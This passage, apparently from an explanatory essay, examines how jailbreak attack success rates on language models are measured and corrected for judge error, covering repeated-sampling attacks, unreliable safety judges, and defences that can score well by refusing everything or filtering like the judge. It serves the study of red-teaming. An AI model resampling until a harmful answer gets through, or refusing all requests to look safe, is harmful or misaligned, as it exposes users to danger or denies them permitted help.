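Those estimates add uncertainty. For n judged responses, and a labelled set with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With p as the observed rate, it is

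[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + α² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

If n is 1,000 and people label 100 responses of each kind, the standard error in the 2% example is about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so labelling 1,000 harmless responses instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points, while labelling more harmful ones would make almost no difference. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

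The corrected rate can also be negative if the observed rate is lower than the estimate of f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, sets such results to zero. Its judge wrongly matched three of 94 pairs in the labelled set, so any observed rate below 3.2% becomes zero after correction. One more mistake would have raised that threshold to 4.3%.

### Why one correction may not fit two attacks

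Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid when harmful responses are more common in the test than in the labelled set, but it requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether a response is harmful. An attack can break this condition by changing the style of the responses.

Suppose attacks A and B both have a true success rate of 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. The judge's false-positive rate is 5% for A but 15% for B, because B produces garbled responses that resemble compliance. The observed rates are then 13.5% for A and 22.5% for B. If the evaluator corrects both with A's error rates, A's corrected rate is 10%, which is right, but B's is (0.225 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20.6%. The false difference grows from 9 percentage points to 10.6 because the correction divides it by 0.85, the sensitivity minus A's false-positive rate.

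When s and f are closer together, the division magnifies the error much more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge marked answers to ordinary biology questions as correct or incorrect. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's equivalent of s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other.

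Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with the human-labelled rate and adjusts it:

human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on labelled responses).

The weight λ approaches zero as the judge's verdicts approach random guesses. This estimate of 14.9 points had the right sign but was too high, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference.

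A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right on 80% of responses from each, yet the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. In this example, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator needs both rates for every combination of attack and target.

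### How reliable are the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open models under five kinds of attack, including unmodified harmful requests. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. For unmodified requests, one judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from the larger Gemma model.

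The human raters saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This sample left out most ordinary refusals, which any judge should classify correctly, and included harmless responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The four judges would therefore probably be more accurate on the full set of responses from an attack. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

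But attack success rates depend on the responses StrongREJECT flags as harmful, and most of these were false alarms. Human raters judged 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so they agreed with StrongREJECT on about 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) Raters counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work, so a strict definition of harm doesn't explain the low agreement.

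*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often responses are harmful. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, precision is 67% when 10% of responses are harmful and 27% when 2% are. An evaluator therefore can't reuse one attack's precision for another, even if the judge's error rates are the same.

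Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently more resistant. Combining several judges improved agreement with people but didn't remove the effect.

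Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million responses. Success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. This shows that changing the judge can matter as much as changing the attack, although without human labels it doesn't show which judge was right.

### Repeated attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

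1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Success rates for one attempt and for the best of 100 therefore measure different things, even if papers call both "attack success rate".

False positives accumulate in the same way. If a model gives 100 harmless responses and the judge has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance that it flags at least one is again 63%. An attack that stops at the first flagged response would count this as a success.

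Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a 2023 model. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first attack could choose the best of 392 responses per request, while the second had only one response. If an attack had a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

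They also sent the 160 requests from the earlier study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without changing the wording. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but many of the other jailbreaks were below 60%. Tests of a new attack therefore need a control that repeats the original request just as many times.

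An evaluator can't convert an average success rate for one attempt into a rate for 100 attempts. Suppose the average over 100 requests is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance, about 63 will succeed at least once in 100 attempts each. If one request always succeeds and the others never do, only that one will succeed. To find the rate for 100 attempts, the evaluator has to measure the chance of success for each request separately.

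The opposite error is to test each request only once, with the model set to always pick the most likely next word. Beyer and colleagues call this the most common setup in robustness research. A model can refuse every request in such a test and still give some users harmful answers, because deployed chatbots normally choose words with some randomness.

### Can these evaluations show progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and evaluate than attacks on classifiers, and that another decade of research may bring little progress. People still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers found worse cases than people could. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Adaptive attacks are also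 harder to design when neither the goal nor the permitted changes are precisely defined.

A judge can also favour a defence that filters responses with a similar model. The filter will block most of what the judge would flag, so the defence may get a nearly perfect score. Harmful responses that both models miss won't be counted. A defence can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so the evaluator has to measure how useful the model remains. When companies change their models without notice, other researchers can't repeat the test.

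Beyer and colleagues focus on problems that better experiments could reduce. Most safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Small technical choices also change the measured success rate. The same attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests across five reasonable setups, but on 47% when the researchers left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

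They recommend larger datasets, equal budgets and human checks on a sample of responses for each new attack or defence. These steps would make results easier to compare, but they wouldn't settle what counts as harmful. Rando and colleagues therefore suggest that research meant to advance scientific understanding should study narrower, precisely defined problems. Text scoring fits this description, though Tamber and colleagues didn't test whether their results apply to models that write free text.

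Beyer and colleagues also argue for continuing to use imperfect evaluations. Small datasets make experiments affordable, and even 50 requests can show a large effect. If one attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests and another on five, the difference is 80 percentage points, with a standard error of about six. Judge errors of a few points couldn't explain that difference, but allowing one attack more attempts than the other could.

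They also argue that image generation improved quickly despite flawed measures of quality. The comparison with security seems weak, because people can see when a picture has improved but can't see an attack that nobody has found.

Some claims can be tested without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that only look for examples of failure. If a developer claims that a model never gives a certain kind of dangerous answer, one such answer, confirmed by a human expert, disproves the claim, however many attempts it took and whatever the judge's error rate.

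Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but they distinguish this from security against the strongest attack. The average success rate over many attacks can fall while one attack still works on every request.
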